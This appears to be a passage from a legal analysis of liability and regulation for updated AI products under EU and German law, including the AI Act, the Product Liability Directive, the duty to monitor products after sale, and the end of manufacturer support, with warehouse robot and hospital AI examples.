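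The AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over include those on risk management, monitoring and incident reporting, but not Article 25. Unless the Commission adds something similar, an integrator who becomes the robot's manufacturer will need a contract to find out how the detector fails.

Article 25 will still matter to hospitals because medical devices remain covered by the AI Act. But the Commission may limit some of the Act's high-risk duties, including those in Article 25, where medical device law protects people equally well.

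Under the AI Act, a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the system's intended purpose. A hospital that adjusts an alert threshold within the vendor's settings will probably stay a user, but it may become the provider if it retrains the model on its own patients' data and the original assessment did not plan for this. The rule could discourage the local tuning that the sepsis studies suggest hospitals need.

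Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that providers can decide strategically how broad to make the original assessment. A vendor that plans for local retraining and tests the procedure keeps responsibility for it. If the vendor plans for very few changes, the hospital has to choose between using a badly fitting model and becoming a provider itself.

Schnurr also gives a hypothetical case in which the rule works poorly. A hospital uses one vendor's program to rate patients' risk before surgery and another vendor's program to warn staff if a patient gets worse afterwards. The warning program sets looser alarm limits for patients with a low risk rating. The first vendor then recalibrates its ratings on newer data, which makes them more accurate for elderly patients. The update is part of a change plan declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification.

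But the same rating now means something different, and the warning program may miss patients it used to catch. Nobody changed the warning program, and its vendor may not know about the update. Only the hospital is certain to know that the two programs are connected, so it needs advance notice of updates and time to test the programs together.

### Is it still the same system?

A safety assessment applies to a particular system, so someone has to decide whether an updated version still counts as that system. The version number is too strict a test, because it changes even when the vendor only corrects a spelling mistake. But a vendor can also replace the whole model and keep the product name, so the name is too loose a test.

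In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) proposes a philosophical account in which a system remains the same over time if it keeps the same function and the same requirements for working properly, and meets those requirements to the same overall degree. The requirements may include accuracy, fairness and explanations.

Ferrario applies the test to a hypothetical emergency department, where a program sorts patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak, the vendor retrains the program every night for about a month, adds fairness rules and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's engineers also alter it, without the vendor's oversight. Its accuracy stays stable, and the vendor insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree. By Ferrario's test, it has probably become a new system because its requirements changed, unless the vendor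 had set out those changes in advance.

The test is useful because it covers more than accuracy. Taken literally, though, it is too strict, because even an improvement changes how well the system meets its requirements and would therefore make it a different system. The overall score can also hide a harmful change, for instance if faster answers offset worse decisions about older patients. A regulator could avoid both problems by setting a minimum for each requirement and for each important group of patients. A system that stayed above every minimum after an update would count as the same system.

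The vendor in this case has licensed the program to twelve institutions. If each adjusts its own copy, a year of good results at one may be weak evidence of how the others will perform. The institutions would need to share their settings along with their results.

### Who pays after an injury

Compensation follows separate rules. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will apply to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, without requiring proof that they were careless, and expressly treats software as a product.

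Under the older directive, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist at the time of sale. Under the new one, that defence fails if the defect comes from an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. An update is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer supplies or authorises it, or is able to supply it. The directive does not itself require manufacturers to provide updates, but a manufacturer that withholds a necessary one may have to pay compensation if someone is hurt.

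In the warehouse, a worker hit by the robot could claim compensation from the manufacturer over the retrained detector. If the integrator's speed change was a substantial modification outside the manufacturer's control, the integrator counts as a manufacturer too. When several firms are liable, the worker can claim the full amount from any of them, and the firm that pays can try to recover a share from the others. The operator's contribution to the accident does not reduce what a liable manufacturer owes the worker.

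A court can help the worker find out which change caused the collision by ordering a firm to disclose relevant evidence. If the firm refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the firm proves otherwise. This gives each firm a reason to keep records of its settings and versions.

The directive compensates people but not companies, so the warehouse could not use it to claim for damaged stock. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product, unless the country concerned has removed that defence. The operator is not liable under the directive just for running the robot. In Germany, statutory accident insurance normally pays the injured worker, who usually cannot sue the employer, and the insurer can then seek reimbursement from the manufacturer.

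### The German duty to keep watching

German courts developed a duty for manufacturers to monitor their products after sale long before products had software updates. The duty comes from general tort law, so liability depends on whether the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care. Brenner (2025), in *Die Produktbeobachtungspflicht im digitalen Zeitalter*, distinguishes between a passive duty to deal with complaints and an active duty to look for problems.

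In 1986 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a manufacturer may have to watch for dangers from accessories it didn't make. The case concerned the death of a rider on a Honda motorcycle fitted with another company's handlebar fairing. By analogy, robot makers that know integrators often raise their robots' speed limits could have to investigate whether that is safe. But Brenner does not extend the ruling to every danger in a network of connected products, and excludes dangers that arise from a fault in another firm's product in an open system.

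Connected products also make it less clear how much monitoring is reasonable. A manufacturer that already receives late-braking data from its robots will find it hard to justify ignoring them, but requiring it to collect every camera image from every warehouse would be expensive and intrusive. Brenner therefore separates the duty to analyse existing data from any duty to collect more, and considers sampling as a way to limit the burden.

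A manufacturer that finds a danger has to respond, but not always with a repair. In a 2008 case about nursing beds, the Federal Court of Justice held that the manufacturer did not have to pay for refitting them, because a warning was enough for the care insurer to deal with the danger. A warning is less useful for a learned detector, because a warehouse can slow the robots down or stop using them but cannot retrain the detector. An update is usually the better remedy, and it costs the manufacturer much less than recalling thousands of beds.

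### When support ends

German law sets no fixed end date for the duty to observe a product. Brenner argues that this duty weakens with time, and that a duty to recall can be reduced to a duty to warn. That is reasonable for a kettle, whose dangers are mostly known after ten years. But a ten-year-old robot may encounter new packaging, clothing and lamps every season, so the need to observe it may not decline.

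Support can also stop suddenly. Brenner quotes reports about the Basis Peak, an Intel smartwatch that could overheat and burn its wearer. Intel tried to fix the fault with an update, then recalled the watch and ended all online services for it. Customers had until 31 December 2016 to retrieve their data. In December 2024 Embodied, which made a talking robot for children called Moxie, announced that it was closing after failing to raise money. The robots depended on its servers, so families faced losing a working machine. Embodied's engineers later released software that let owners run their own server.

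Three separate losses follow when a manufacturer disappears:

| What stops | Effect in the warehouse | Preparation that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | The detector stays frozen while the building changes | A narrower set of conditions in which the robot can keep running |
| Online services | The robots may lose maps, routes or remote help | Software that runs on the operator's own computers |
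| Data access | The operator loses logs that show late braking | Regular copies in a format that others can read |

A robot whose manufacturer no longer exists can still be safe. If the lighting, speed and layout stay the same, the old safety evidence still applies, and the operator can check the robot with test dummies. Each change makes it harder to justify keeping the robot, because nobody can retrain it. Some changes are outside the operator's control, such as the discovery of a security flaw that attackers can exploit. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will generally require manufacturers to provide at least five years of security support for connected products, but this only helps if the manufacturer still exists. The Act also does not require manufacturers to retrain a robot when an operator installs new lamps.

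If the integrator takes over support, it could become the manufacturer of the modified robot without having the documents needed to assess it. The European Union requires machine manufacturers to keep their technical documentation for at least ten years and to give relevant source code to the authorities on a justified request. Neither rule entitles the operator to a copy, and a manufacturer that goes bankrupt may not keep the documentation.

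An operator can prepare for the end of support by having the manufacturer deposit the necessary material with a third party, who releases it if support ends. For a learned component, the deposit needs the trained model, the tools that run it, the test scenarios with their results and, if possible, the training data, as well as the source code. The manufacturer may be unable to include the training data if they contain personal images or if a supplier's licence prevents it. The operator can keep its own logs more easily, because since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has given users of connected products a right to much of the data those products generate.

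An injured person can recover little from an insolvent firm, even when its liability is clear. The Product Liability Directive allows countries to use compensation funds when the liable firms are insolvent or no longer exist, but does not require them to. Compulsory insurance would be more reliable, provided it also covers claims made after the firm closes.

A manufacturer that wants to end support may also consider switching the machines off. Samsung did something similar with the Galaxy Note 7, a phone that could catch fire, by releasing an update that stopped the battery from charging. Switching a product off protects people who ignore a warning, but it also stops them from using something they own. In a warehouse it could also create hazards, for example if forty robots stop in the aisles during an evacuation. The manufacturer should therefore give notice, and the operator needs a way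 to park the robots before the shutdown.

### Who should carry the risk?

The competing proposals place the main risk on different firms, which gives each firm a different reason to prevent harm. To compare them, suppose that dim lighting causes accidents costing an average of €10,000 a year in each affected warehouse. Better lamps would prevent them for €2,000 a year per warehouse. The manufacturer could instead maintain a detector that works in dim light for €60,000 a year in total, which is cheaper than lamps only if more than 30 warehouses are dim.

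Concentrating liability on the manufacturer works well for faults that many customers share. In the example with 50 warehouses, the manufacturer would face losses of €500,000 a year, so it would spend €60,000 on the detector. It can also spread the cost through its prices. But if only one warehouse were dim, the manufacturer would not pay for the detector, and the operator would have no direct financial reason to pay for lamps. Manufacturers might also forbid useful changes, or lock integrators out of the settings, to avoid paying for other people's mistakes.

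Schwartz (2025), in *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge*, examines versions of this idea for cars, including stricter liability for manufacturers and treating the manufacturer as the vehicle's keeper. Treating the manufacturer as keeper would suit a robotaxi company that runs its own fleet, but is less suitable when a car's owner fails to clean its sensors.

In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance and a €2 million limit on compensation for death or injury. Its definition of "operator" included firms that run the system in the background, for instance by supplying data and support. The Commission did not take up the plan, and in 2025 it withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

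Strict operator liability gives the warehouse a strong reason to check its lamps, train its staff and stop a robot when its safety is in doubt. An injured visitor also knows whom to claim from. But operators cannot repair the model, and the manufacturer would improve the detector only if customers demanded it or sued to recover their losses. A small warehouse has little power to do either. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that covers many warehouses can spot a shared fault and refuse to insure the robot until the manufacturer corrects it.

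A third approach is to divide responsibility by contract. The AI Act already requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with most of its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. Contracts can be very precise, and one for the warehouse could set a minimum light level, require two weeks' notice of a retrained detector, and prohibit the integrator from raising the speed without a joint test.

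But firms can only negotiate over risks they know about, and the stronger one can push its liability onto the weaker. Contracts also do not bind someone who never signed them, such as a delivery driver walking through the warehouse.

Some writers propose giving the machine legal personality so that it could be sued. This adds little unless the machine also has money or insurance, and it could let the firms behind the machine avoid paying.

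A combination looks better than any of these alone. An injured person should be able to claim the full amount from either the manufacturer or the operator, without having to work out which firm made the mistake. The firms can then split the compensation according to who knew about the danger and who could have removed it. EU product liability law now provides much of this for claims against manufacturers, and Germany's rules for vehicle keepers provide it for claims against operators of cars. German law has no general equivalent for operators of warehouse robots, so a visitor injured only because of the dim lamps would still have to prove that the warehouse operator was careless.
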